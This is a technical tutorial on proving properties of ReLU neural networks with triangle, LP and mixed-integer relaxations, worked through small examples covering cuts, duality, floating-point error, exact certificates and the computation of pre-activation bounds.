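The equality means that adding the triangle inequalities for l and u can't raise the optimum of the LP relaxation if the mixed-integer program already uses u and −l as its constants. The large speed-up Ehlers measured for Gurobi therefore probably came from good values of l and u that the original encoding lacked, not from the triangle inequalities themselves.

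Bunel and colleagues relate the triangle relaxation to the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly tight linear relaxations for problems with 0–1 variables. The lowest level, level 0, only drops the whole-number requirement, so it corresponds to the triangle relaxation. Higher levels would constrain groups of ReLUs jointly instead of relaxing each one separately.

Even splitting a problem into cases doesn't require indicators. Zhou and colleagues show that setting z = 0 in the LP relaxation has the same effect as lowering that neuron's u to 0 in the triangle relaxation, and setting z = 1 the same effect as raising l to 0. In either case the triangle collapses to a line segment. Its three inequalities then no longer imply both bounds on a, so the program needs the missing bound as a separate constraint to match the LP relaxation exactly.

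### One constant instead of two

The same elimination works for the encoding of Cheng and colleagues, which has a single constant M in both upper limits. The limits h ≤ M·z and h ≤ a + M(1 − z) meet at z = (a + M)/(2M), and eliminating z gives

h ≤ (a + M)/2.

This is Ehlers's upper limit with −M in place of l and M in place of u. Using a single constant for both bounds gives the triangle for the interval [−M, M], even if the neuron's bounds are much narrower. The smallest M allowed is max(−l, u). With that choice, the limit equals Ehlers's when u = −l. Otherwise, the line still meets the ReLU's graph at one end of [l, u] but is too high at the other by half the difference between u and −l.

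For the neurons of the running example, M = 3, so the upper limit is h ≤ (a + 3)/2. It is correct at a = 3, but at a = −1 it allows h to reach 1, although the ReLU gives 0 and the triangle allows only 0. The sum of the two pre-activations is a1 + a2 = 2x1 + 2, so

h1 + h2 ≤ (a1 + a2)/2 + M = x1 + 1 + M ≤ 2 + M.

The bound on f is therefore 4.6 − 2 − M = 2.6 − M, which is −0.4 for M = 3. A larger M gives a looser bound: −1.4 for M = 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic, and −97.4 for M = 100. The exact MIP would return 0.6 in every case.

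Bunel and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by solving exact mixed-integer programs with both encodings. They took the pre-activation bounds for both from the Planet relaxation, set the single constant to M = max(−l, u) for each neuron, and had the solver search for any solution with a non-positive output. The single-constant encoding performed worse than the one with separate constants on 188 properties of the aircraft networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Their paper prints the single-constant limit with −M where it should have +M.

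Another variant kept the separate constants but computed l and u with interval arithmetic, and it was much slower than all the others. The tightness of the bounds therefore mattered more than the number of constants. The experiment measured solving times, not the relaxation's optimum, so it shows the effect of looser bounds only indirectly.

On Ehlers's 500 vehicle problems, which use a shallower network, a variant's reliability depended on how it searched, not on its choice of constants. All three variants that searched for any solution with a non-positive output returned some false counterexamples. They stopped at solutions with an output of exactly zero, some of which did not match the network's real behaviour. These errors arose because solvers accept values very close to 0 or 1 as integers, and the large constants in the encoding magnify the difference. For example, if a solver accepts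 z = 0.000001 as 0 and u is 10,000, h can be 0.01 when it should be 0. A variant that minimised the output, and stopped only when it found a negative value, solved all 500 problems correctly.

### Looser relaxations of one neuron

Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, used a simpler relaxation. According to Bunel and colleagues, it kept h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a but replaced the sloping upper limit with the constant h ≤ u. The triangle is tighter. Since a ≤ u, the fraction (a − l)/(u − l) is at most 1, so Ehlers's upper limit, u(a − l)/(u − l), is never above u.

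For the running example, all these relaxations have the same lower limits on h and differ only in the upper one. Since f = 4.6 − h1 − h2, minimising f pushes both post-activations up to that limit. With the triangle,

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75(a1 + a2 + 2) = 0.75(2x1 + 4) ≤ 4.5,

so f is at least 0.1. The relaxation attains this value at every input with x1 = 1, the same edge of the box on which the network reaches its true minimum. The table compares the results, with the area measured between a = −1 and a = 3.

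| Treatment of each ReLU | Upper limit on h | Largest h at a = 2 | Area of permitted (a, h) | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box relaxation (Reluplex) | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | −1.4 |
| LP relaxation with M = 3 | (a + 3)/2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| LP relaxation with constants u and −l | 0.75(a + 1) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75(a + 1) | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Exact ReLU | max(a, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |

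Only the triangle relaxation and the equivalent LP relaxation are tight enough to prove the property. Their bound is still 0.5 below the true value, and the gap can be much larger on other networks.

The box relaxation is no tighter than interval arithmetic here, because the lower limits h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a have no effect when every post-activation enters f with a minus sign. In a network with mixed signs, these limits can help. For example, to bound h1 − x1 from below, interval arithmetic uses h1 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1, which gives −1. The limit h1 ≥ a1 = x1 + x2 + 1 instead gives h1 − x1 ≥ x2 + 1, which is at least 0 because x2 ≥ −1.

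Another common relaxation keeps the triangle's upper line but replaces its two lower lines with a single line through the origin, parallel to the upper one: h ≥ u·a/(u − l). The permitted pairs form a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, credit this relaxation to Weng and colleagues and rank it between a naive relaxation and the triangle.

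In the running example, the parallelogram also gives 0.1, since only the upper limit matters. The relaxations differ when minimising h1 alone. The triangle and the box relaxation both give the true minimum of 0, but the parallelogram allows h1 = −0.75 at a1 = −1. The parallelogram is never tighter than the triangle, but it can be tighter or looser than Reluplex's box relaxation, depending on the output. It is faster than the triangle because a single line on each side gives the bound a closed formula, whereas Lu and Kumar note that the triangle requires an iterative solver.

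A tighter relaxation doesn't guarantee a better verifier. When Bunel and colleagues ran existing tools on the 188 aircraft properties, Reluplex, which uses a looser relaxation than Planet, solved more of them, about 79 per cent within two hours each. The tools also differ in how they split the problem into cases and search for counterexamples, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxations.

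### Constraints that link several indicators

The proof that the two programs have the same optimum relied on each indicator appearing only in its own neuron's constraints. If a constraint contains the indicators of two neurons, there may be no values of z that satisfy all the constraints for a given solution of the triangle relaxation.

A second small network shows the effect. Let the inputs range over the same box, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], and let

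a1 = x1 + x2 − 1,  a2 = x1 − x2 − 1,  h1 = max(a1, 0),  h2 = max(a2, 0),  f = −h1 − h2.

As in the first network, the sum h1 + h2 is largest at a corner of the box. It equals 1 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners, so the true minimum of f is −1.

Both pre-activations range over [−3, 1], so the triangle's upper limit is h ≤ (a + 3)/4 for each neuron. Adding the two limits gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (a1 + a2 + 6)/4 = (2x1 + 4)/4 ≤ 1.5.

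The triangle relaxation therefore gives −1.5, and so does the LP relaxation. One input that attains this bound is (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 0. The network outputs 0 there, but the relaxation allows the post-activations z1 and z2 to both be 0.75.

These values treat each neuron as three-quarters on, although the two are never active together. The sum of their pre-activations is a1 + a2 = 2x1 − 2, which is at most 0 because x1 is at most 1. If one pre-activation is positive, the other must be negative. We can express this as a constraint on the indicators:

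z1 + z2 ≤ 1.

Since u = 1 for both neurons, the LP relaxation already includes h1 ≤ z1 and h2 ≤ z2. With the new constraint, h1 + h2 ≤ z1 + z2 ≤ 1, so the lower bound on f rises from −1.5 to −1, the true minimum.

The added constraint is a cutting plane, or cut, because it removes points from the relaxation but none that the network can produce. We set the indicators as before, with z = 1 only for neurons with a positive pre-activation. Any allowed input gives at most one such neuron, so the network's actual values also satisfy the cut.

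Zhang and colleagues define a valid cut as one that removes no whole-number solution of the MIP, and this cut meets that definition except in one borderline case. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 0, so the MIP also allows z1 = z2 = 1, which the cut removes. But z1 = z2 = 0 is still allowed and gives the same output for that input, so the cut doesn't change the network's true minimum output.

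The triangle relaxation already contains the equations that imply a1 + a2 ≤ 0, but it still allows both post-activations to be positive because each triangle depends only on its own neuron's range. With the indicators, we can write a constraint that the neurons can't both be on. Zhou and colleagues give a general formula for excluding a combination of on and off states. It reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 1 for two neurons that can't both be on, and to z1 + z2 ≥ 1 for two that can't both be off. Cuts may also combine indicators with pre-activations and post-activations from any layer, and some verifiers generate cuts automatically.

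We can still eliminate the indicators after adding a cut. In this example, z1 must be at least h1 and z2 at least h2, so eliminating z1 and z2 from z1 + z2 ≤ 1 leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 1. Adding that inequality to the triangle relaxation also gives the bound −1. When many cuts share indicators, however, eliminating the indicators one by one can produce a very large number of inequalities. Keeping them in the program is then usually simpler, although it adds one variable per unstable neuron.

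## How does solving either program give a lower bound on the output?

Both relaxations reduce finding a lower bound on f* to solving a single linear program. If the program's minimum is at least zero, the property holds. But solvers round numbers, so we must account for the rounding error before the value they return counts as a proof.

### The procedure

A verifier that uses the triangle relaxation takes these steps:

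1. Append the property to the network, which gives the scalar output f.
2. Compute pre-activation bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, layer by layer.
3. Write down the constraints for every layer, with the three triangle inequalities for each unstable neuron.
4. Minimise f with a linear-programming solver, and read off the minimum and the input at which it occurs.

With the LP relaxation, only step 3 changes.

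Let x* be an allowed input at which the network reaches its true minimum f*. The network's run on x* satisfies all the constraints, as every real run does, so the program's minimum is at most f* and is therefore a valid lower bound.

The second line depends on l and u being correct. Suppose a faulty calculation gave u = 1.5 instead of 3 for both neurons of the running example. The triangles would then limit a1 + a2, which equals 2x1 + 2, to at most 3, excluding every input with x1 above 0.5. The program would return 1.6, which is not a valid lower bound because the network can output 0.6. Too high a value of u would only loosen the result.

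The same argument applies to the set of all possible outputs. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a relaxation as a convex set that encloses the network's true outputs. If every output in the convex set is safe, so is every true output. In the running example, the true outputs range from 0.6 to 4.6 and the relaxed outputs from 0.1 to 4.6, so neither set contains a negative number. Anderson and colleagues also point out that a certificate for the worst case covers inputs drawn at random from the same box, whatever their distribution.

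### Proved, disproved or unknown

A negative optimum neither proves nor disproves the property, but the solver also returns the input at which it found that optimum. The verifier should run the real network on this input. If the real output is negative, the input is a counterexample and the property is false. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The running example can produce all three verdicts if we change the property. The relaxation reaches its minimum wherever x1 = 1, so take (1, 0) as the input that the solver returns. To check that f is at least some number c, the verifier minimises f − c:

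| Property | Relaxation's minimum of f − c | Network's f − c at (1, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved |
| f ≥ 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | unknown |
| f ≥ 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 | disproved |

The statement f ≥ 0.3 is true, since f* = 0.6, but this relaxation can't prove f ≥ c for any c above 0.1. The two numbers in each row still bound the true minimum of f − c, which lies between 0.1 and 0.6 in the first row. To get a definite answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases and repeat the procedure on each.

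An "unknown" result is not weak evidence that the property holds. For example, the network from the end of the previous section, with f = −h1 − h2, has a true minimum of −1, so the property f ≥ −0.5 is false. The relaxation's minimum of f is −1.5, which again occurs wherever x1 = 1. At (1, 0) the network outputs 0, which satisfies the property, but at (1, 1) it outputs −1, which violates it. Which of these inputs the solver returns can depend on its algorithm. A simplex solver stops at a corner of the feasible region, here (1, 1) or (1, −1), and so finds the violation. An interior-point solver tends towards the middle of the set of optimal points, here (1, 0), and may miss the violation.

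A verifier can skip the minimisation and, like Planet, only test whether the linear program has a solution with f ≤ 0. If it has none, every real output is positive. Bunel and colleagues describe both approaches and recommend minimising in practice. In their tests on networks that predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, properties that were true or false by a wide margin were easy for the solvers, and those with a small margin were significantly harder. Small margins are harder for a relaxation alone because it proves a true property only if its bound falls short of f* by no more than f* itself.

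### The example as a sum of inequalities

The previous section found the optimum of the running example without a solver. Adding the two upper limits gave h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5x1 + 3, so f ≥ 1.6 − 1.5x1 ≥ 0.1. This calculation multiplies some of the program's constraints by constants and adds the results. Written out in full, it is:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1 − 0.75a1 ≤ 0.75 | 1 | h1 − 0.75a1 ≤ 0.75 |
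| h2 − 0.75a2 ≤ 0.75 | 1 | h2 − 0.75a2 ≤ 0.75 |
| a1 − x1 − x2 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75a1 − 0.75x1 − 0.75x2 = 0.75 |
| a2 − x1 + x2 = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75a2 − 0.75x1 + 0.75x2 = 0.75 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1.5 | 1.5x1 ≤ 1.5 |
| Sum | | h1 + h2 ≤ 4.5 |

Anyone who has the five multipliers can confirm the bound by addition, without knowing how the solver found them.

### Weak duality

The same method works for any linear program. We can collect all the variables in a list v and write the constraints as Av ≤ b, replacing each equation with two opposite inequalities. The output is f = k − c·v, where k is a constant. In the example, k = 4.6 and c·v = h1 + h2.

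Now choose a list y of multipliers, one for each constraint. They must satisfy y ≥ 0, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, and yᵀA = c, so that the weighted constraints add up to c·v on the left. Every point that satisfies the constraints then has

c·v = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb, and so f ≥ k − yᵀb.

This fact is called weak duality, and the two conditions on y are the dual constraints. The dual problem is to choose the y that gives the highest bound k − yᵀb. By strong duality, this bound equals the optimum of the original program, so the multipliers can prove every bound that the relaxation implies.

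The multipliers don't have to be the best ones. In the example, another valid choice multiplies h1 ≤ 0.75a1 + 0.75 by 4 and a1 ≤ h1 by 3. The terms in a1 cancel, leaving h1 ≤ 3. Doing the same for the second neuron gives h1 + h2 ≤ 6 and f ≥ −1.4, the interval-arithmetic bound. Any weighted average of two valid lists is valid too, and its bound is the same average of their bounds:

| Weight on the best multipliers | Lower bound on f |
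|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A solver that improves its multipliers step by step could stop at 0.025, since the bound is already positive. Zhang and colleagues don't solve their dual problem exactly, because any valid setting of the dual variables gives a lower bound. Many of the fast methods for large networks also work with the dual.

A solver that stops early is guaranteed to give a lower bound only if it has valid multipliers. Some solvers instead lower f while moving through points that satisfy the original constraints. If such a solver stops too soon, its current value is above the relaxation's optimum and may also be above f*. For example, x = (0, 0), the centre of the box, with h1 = h2 = 1 satisfies every constraint and gives f = 2.6, which is not a lower bound on the network's output.

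### Why the printed optimum is not yet a proof

So far the arithmetic has been exact. Linear-programming solvers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, so most operations introduce a small rounding error. Solvers also accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly, typically by up to about a millionth.

Slightly violating a constraint tends to lower the printed value, which is safe. If the solver accepts x1 = 1.000001 in the example, the bound becomes 0.0999985 instead of 0.1. Stopping slightly before the optimum is more dangerous, because it leaves the printed value too high. Suppose the solver treats any improvement of less than 0.000001 per unit of a variable as zero. If that variable can still move by 10,000 units, f could fall by another 0.01. A relaxation whose true optimum is −0.005 might then appear to prove the property.

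Solvers can also make larger errors. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima of Linear Programs* warns that they sometimes return a poor approximation to the optimum without reporting any problem. Solvers have given wrong answers even to mixed-integer programs in which every coefficient was a small integer.

Bunel and colleagues found false counterexamples on the vehicle-collision problems, caused by large constants in the mixed-integer encoding. They also got false counterexamples when they gave the solver the ReLUs directly and let it build its own encoding. These problems were unusually sensitive because they came from a search for the largest region around a training example on which the network's prediction stays the same, so the worst-case output was extremely close to zero in some of them. They saw no such errors on the aircraft networks.

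Running the network once on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is valid. Bunel and colleagues gave a solver no credit for an invalid counterexample, even if the property was false. If a solver returns only the word "verified", the user has no equally simple way to check the result, because there is no input to run through the network.

Verifiers have also produced false proofs in practice. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their floating-point implementations.

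### Repairing an approximate bound

Weak duality lets the verifier get a valid lower bound even when the solver is unreliable. The verifier takes the multipliers from the solver and recomputes the bound from them, instead of using the optimum the solver reports.

The returned multipliers will rarely satisfy yᵀA = c exactly, so some terms fail to cancel. Let r = c − yᵀA be the leftover coefficients. For nonnegative multipliers,

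c·v = yᵀAv + r·v ≤ yᵀb + r·v.

The last term is small if the multipliers are nearly right, and interval arithmetic can bound it if every variable has a known range. Guilbeau and colleagues trace this method to a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina.

Suppose the solver returns 0.74 instead of 0.75 as the multiplier for the equation that defines a1. The right-hand sides now add up to 4.49, which seems to give f ≥ 0.11. That is higher than the relaxation's true optimum, so it can't be a correct bound for the relaxation. Keeping the terms that no longer cancel gives

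h1 + h2 ≤ 4.49 + 0.01a1 − 0.01x1 − 0.01x2.

Since a1 is at most 3 and both inputs are at least −1, the extra terms add at most 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05. The sum is therefore at most 4.54, and f ≥ 0.06. The error lowers the bound by 0.04, but the new bound is valid and still proves the property.

Rounding errors in the recomputation must not make the bound invalid. Directed rounding prevents this by setting the processor to round each result in the safe direction. To two decimal places, 1/3 becomes 0.34 where a larger number is safe and 0.33 where a smaller one is. Interval arithmetic keeps both numbers throughout, and Guilbeau and colleagues recommend it as simpler and less prone to mistakes.

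The repair takes little computation compared with solving the program. Keil, in *Verified Linear Programming*, says it takes on the order of n² operations when every variable has finite simple bounds. Without such bounds, a leftover coefficient could multiply an arbitrarily large value, and the method would give no useful bound. Network verifiers avoid this problem because the box limits the inputs, l and u limit each pre-activation, and each post-activation lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). These ranges must also be rigorous, so the verifier should round l down and u up when it computes them.

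Even the formulas for a safe bound can contain errors. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign mistakes in two formulas in the 2004 paper, after their own optimisation software had behaved in a contradictory way. More than 30 later works had cited the paper without reporting the mistakes. To see the effect, they took a small investment problem with four variables, and then the same problem with its objective negated:

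| | Original objective | Negated objective |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 14,666.67 | −18,000 |
| "Lower bound" from the printed formula | −30,333.34 | −3,022.57 |
| Lower bound from the corrected formula | 14,526.39 | −18,962.81 |

The printed formula gives a valid but nearly useless bound for the original objective. For the negated objective, it gives a value almost 15,000 above the minimum, which is not a lower bound. The corrected results are valid and lie about 1 and 5 per cent below the exact minima. Solvers report multipliers with different sign conventions, which makes such mistakes more likely.

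Another option is to correct the multipliers. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes an algorithm that projects and then shifts an approximate dual solution until it satisfies every dual constraint exactly. This works for many problems and is faster than solving a series of linear programs in exact arithmetic. In the running example, if both upper limits have a multiplier of 1, the corrected multipliers are exactly 0.75 for each of the a1 and a2 equations, which cancels a1 and a2, and 1.5 for the input limit, which then cancels x1.

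Added constraints, or cuts, need the same care. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) calls a method of generating cuts safe if the inequalities it produces are guaranteed to be valid in exact arithmetic. If rounding makes a cut slightly too strong, it may remove a real behaviour of the network, which exact arithmetic afterwards can't restore.

### Certificates in exact arithmetic

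Computing with fractions avoids rounding. Every floating-point number is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, so a network's stored weights are already exact fractions. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that a verifier should export its multipliers as fractions, so that a separate program can check them. The solver doesn't have to be reliable, because the check doesn't depend on the solver being correct.

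To confirm a claim of the form c·v ≤ τ, the checker tests three conditions:

- every multiplier in y is nonnegative
- yᵀA equals c exactly
- yᵀb is at most τ.

The weak-duality argument above proves that this is sufficient. Gokavarapu also shows that suitable fractions always exist when the claim is true, the constraints have at least one solution and all their coefficients are fractions. For the running example, the multipliers are 1, 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/2. They give h1 + h2 ≤ 9/2, and since 4.6 = 23/5, the bound on f is 23/5 − 9/2 = 1/10.

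The certificate must also cover l and u, since a false value would invalidate the triangle. Each bound is a linear inequality, so it can have its own multipliers. In the example, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 to the equation a1 = x1 + x2 + 1 proves u = 3 for the first neuron. Gokavarapu gives a similar proof that a neuron with pre-activation −2x − 1/5, where x is between 0 and 1, is stable. Adding twice the inequality −x ≤ 0 to the definition shows that the pre-activation is at most −1/5, so the neuron is always off. In deeper layers, the proof of a bound may use triangles from earlier layers, whose bounds then need certificates too.

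A verifier can instead test whether any solution has f ≤ 0. To certify that none does, it needs multipliers that cancel all the variables and leave a contradiction. These multipliers form a Farkas certificate. In the example, f ≤ 0 means −h1 − h2 ≤ −4.6. Adding this to h1 + h2 ≤ 4.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. Gokavarapu proves that a program with d variables and no solution always has a Farkas certificate that uses at most d + 1 constraints, however many constraints the program has. This keeps the record short when a verifier splits a problem into many cases and has to rule out each one.

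A proof by contradiction requires a gap between the bound and the violation it rules out. Another of Gokavarapu's examples has two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons with pre-activations x1 − 3/4 and x2 − 3/4, and the output 1/2 − h1 − h2. The output is never negative, but this property holds with no margin because the smallest output is exactly 0. Adding the constraint "output ≤ 0" therefore produces no contradiction, and Gokavarapu's Farkas certificate excludes only violations of at least 1/12. The direct certificate, with multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1 and 1, is stronger here because it proves that the output is never negative.

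The worked examples have only one or two ReLUs. A certificate for a large network would be much longer, and exact fractions can grow to many digits during the calculation. Checking a list of multipliers still takes far less work than finding it, since the checker only multiplies, adds and compares.

### The network that actually runs

An exact certificate applies to f, the function that the weights define in real arithmetic. The deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so its outputs differ slightly from those of f. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that this can cause guarantees proved in real arithmetic to fail, and that low-precision formats make the problem worse. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, while in the 64-bit format this kind of loss begins at around 9 quadrillion. The rounding also depends on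 the order of the additions, which accelerated hardware may change, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

A positive margin allows for some of this error. If the deployed network's output always lies within δ of f, a certified lower bound of at least δ on f proves that the deployed output is never negative. The running example has a certified bound of 0.1, so it tolerates any implementation error below 0.1. Someone still has to prove that δ holds for the actual code and hardware, and a property that holds by only a millionth leaves almost no room for implementation error.

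The alternative is to verify the program code with its floating-point operations included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical functions, ESBMC made no errors, but it solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 under the same conditions and wrongly reported a violation in 121 more. PeSCo wrongly declared 10 properties true, a kind of mistake that a certificate would have exposed.

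## Where do the pre-activation bounds come from, and how much do they matter?

The triangle for an unstable neuron depends on the pre-activation bounds l and u, which the verifier computes before it builds the linear program. The solver treats them as constants while it minimises f. If they are loose, the bound on f is looser too, and in a deep network the looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

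### What loose bounds cost

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−1, 3], for the two neurons of the running example. It is exact for the first hidden layer of any network whose allowed inputs form a box, because each pre-activation there is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently.

Suppose a cruder calculation gave [−2, 4] instead. These bounds are still correct, since they contain the true range, but the triangle's upper limit becomes h ≤ 4(a + 2)/6. Adding the limits for both neurons gives

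h1 + h2 ≤ (2/3)(a1 + a2 + 4) = (2/3)(2x1 + 6) ≤ 16/3,

so the lower bound on f falls from 0.1 to about −0.73. The verifier can no longer prove the property, although the network and the box haven't changed.

| l and u for both neurons | Upper limit on h | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 3 | 0.75(a + 1) | 0.1 |
| −2 and 3 | 0.6(a + 2) | −0.2 |
| −1 and 4 | 0.8(a + 1) | −0.2 |
| −2 and 4 | 0.67(a + 2) | −0.73 |

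As Grimstad and Andersson point out, the upper limit depends on both constants, so raising l or lowering u always tightens it. In the example, if both ends of each interval move outwards by t, the bound on f becomes 4.6 − (3 + t)²/(2 + t), which reaches zero at t ≈ 0.13. An error of about 3 per cent of the interval's width at each end is therefore enough to make the proof fail.

### Tightening layer by layer

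From the second hidden layer on, interval arithmetic usually overestimates the range, because it ignores the fact that the post-activations feeding a neuron all depend on the same inputs. To see this, add a second-layer neuron to the example:

a3 = h1 + h2 − 5,  h3 = max(a3, 0).

| Method | Upper bound on a3 | Status of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | unstable |
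| Triangle relaxation of the first layer | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 | always off |
| True maximum | 4 − 5 = −1 | always off |

The difference matters if h3 affects the output. Suppose the output is f − h3 instead of f. The true minimum is still 0.6, because h3 is always 0. With the interval bounds l = −5 and u = 1, the triangle allows h3 to reach (a3 + 5)/6 = (h1 + h2)/6, so the relaxation's minimum is 4.6 − (7/6)(4.5) = −0.65. With the bound from the linear program, the verifier can replace h3 by 0, and the relaxation's minimum is 0.1 as before.

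Bunel and colleagues describe the general procedure, which builds the relaxation one layer at a time:

1. Compute l and u for the first hidden layer, and write down that layer's constraints.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, minimise its pre-activation over the program built so far, then maximise it.
3. Use the two optima as that neuron's l and u, and add the layer's constraints to the program.
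4. Repeat until the output, whose minimum is the lower bound on f*.

Each optimum is a valid bound for the same reason as the final one, and needs the same precautions against rounding.

The procedure needs up to two linear programs per neuron, but the verifier can skip both for a neuron that interval arithmetic already shows to be stable. If maximising the pre-activation gives a negative number, as it does for a3, the neuron is always off and the verifier can skip the minimisation. Tjeng and Tedrake's later paper uses this idea under the name progressive tightening. The verifier starts with the bounds that are fastest to compute and refines them only where a slower method could still help.

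### When the cost pays

The aircraft networks have five layers of 50 neurons after the first hidden layer, so one round of tightening takes at most 500 linear programs. Bunel and colleagues (2020) consider this practical for networks of that size and recommend using the tightest bounds available. They also found it faster to build a new solver model for each case and extend it layer by layer, which keeps the programs for early layers small.

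The running time rises quickly with network size, because there are more linear programs and each takes longer. One of their digit classifiers has 4,804 ReLUs, of which 3,136 are in the first hidden layer. The other 1,668 need up to two programs each, or 3,336 in total. A program for the whole network takes more than 2 seconds, so at that rate a round could take nearly two hours, though the programs for early layers should be faster. A reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs takes 0.17 seconds per program, or up to about 150 seconds per round.

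A verifier that splits the problem into cases has to repeat this computation for every case in which it recomputes the bounds. The team tried this on the digit classifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per property. It solved none of the properties, even though the team had chosen ones that a commercial mixed-integer solver could settle in that time. The method that did best on these networks solved a linear program only for the output. For l and u, it used the tighter of the bounds from interval arithmetic and a fast method by Wong and Kolter. It examined many more cases, but each took little time.

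A verifier can also compromise by using linear programs for only one layer in each case and the faster methods for the others. On a set of small networks whose neurons were highly correlated, this did better than recomputing every layer's bounds with linear programs or recomputing none, although the commercial solver beat all three. On large networks, verifiers can instead take l and u from bound-propagation methods such as CROWN, which don't need an LP solver.

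### Adding the negated property

Ehlers's solver, Planet, computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic and uses them to build the relaxation of the whole network. It then adds the condition that the property is violated, minimises and maximises every neuron's value, and rebuilds the relaxation with the new bounds. It repeats this until the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total. To limit time on very large networks, it also stops after 5,000 updates, provided it has updated every neuron at least three times.

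In the previous section, the triangle relaxation couldn't prove f ≥ 0.3 for the running example, because its minimum was 0.1. Adding the condition f ≤ 0.3 requires h1 + h2 ≥ 4.3. The triangles give h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5x1 + 3, so x1 must be at least 13/15, or about 0.87. Since x2 is at least −1, a1 = x1 + x2 + 1 is also at least 0.87, and by symmetry so is a2. Both neurons are therefore on at any input that violates the property.

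In the second round, the verifier can replace h1 with a1 and h2 with a2. The output becomes f = 2.6 − 2x1, which is at least 0.6 and so can't be 0.3 or less. The program therefore has no solution, which proves the property. The same argument proves f ≥ c for any c below 0.6.

These bounds hold only for inputs that violate this particular property. The point (−1, −1) is in the box, but a1 there is −1, below the lower bound of 0.87. A verifier that reused the bound elsewhere might wrongly conclude that the first neuron never switches off. When a classifier has nine rival labels, the layer-by-layer bounds from the previous procedure apply to all nine minimisations, because they depend only on the input box. Ehlers's bounds have to be computed separately for each. They also give less information about the margin, since the contradiction proves that f* is above 0.3 but not by how much.

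Similarly, bounds that a verifier computes after fixing a neuron's state hold only for inputs that put the neuron in that state.

Larger networks probably gain much less from the added condition. Grimstad and Andersson tested a similar idea on ten untrained networks with hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. They first allowed the output to lie anywhere in [−1, 1], then required it to be exactly 0. They measured tightness by averaging the interval widths in each layer and summing the averages. Requiring an output of 0 reduced this total by only 1.4 per cent when they computed the bounds with linear programs, and by 24 per cent when they used exact mixed-integer programs.

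Their explanation uses interval arithmetic. Suppose n neurons with equal ranges and weights feed into a sum. A limit on the sum tightens the bounds on the individual neurons only if it removes more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of the sum's range. Otherwise, whatever value one neuron takes, the others can take values that satisfy the limit. The threshold is 99 per cent for 100 neurons but only 50 per cent for two. In the running example, requiring h1 + h2 ≥ 4.3 removes 72 per cent of the interval range [0, 6], which is why the condition tightens the bounds so well there.

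### Old bounds on a smaller box

Bounds computed for a box remain valid on any smaller box inside it, so a verifier that splits the input box could keep its old triangles and change only the input limits. This saves time but gives a weaker result. Suppose both inputs of the running example range over [−r, r]:

| r | Minimum with the old l and u | Minimum with recomputed l and u | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
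| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The relaxation becomes exact at r = 0.5 if the bounds are recomputed, because both neurons become stable there. With the old bounds, it remains inexact even when the box has shrunk to the single point (0, 0), since the triangles for [−1, 3] still allow each post-activation to be as large as 1.5 when its true value is 1.

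Bunel and colleagues made the same comparison on trained networks in their first paper. They centred a box on the input with the smallest output and shrank it repeatedly, computing the lower bound each time with both the old constraints and rebuilt ones. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on a vehicle-collision network, and the difference was larger on one of the deeper aircraft networks. A larger difference is expected in a deeper network, since tighter bounds in one layer also tighten those in later layers.

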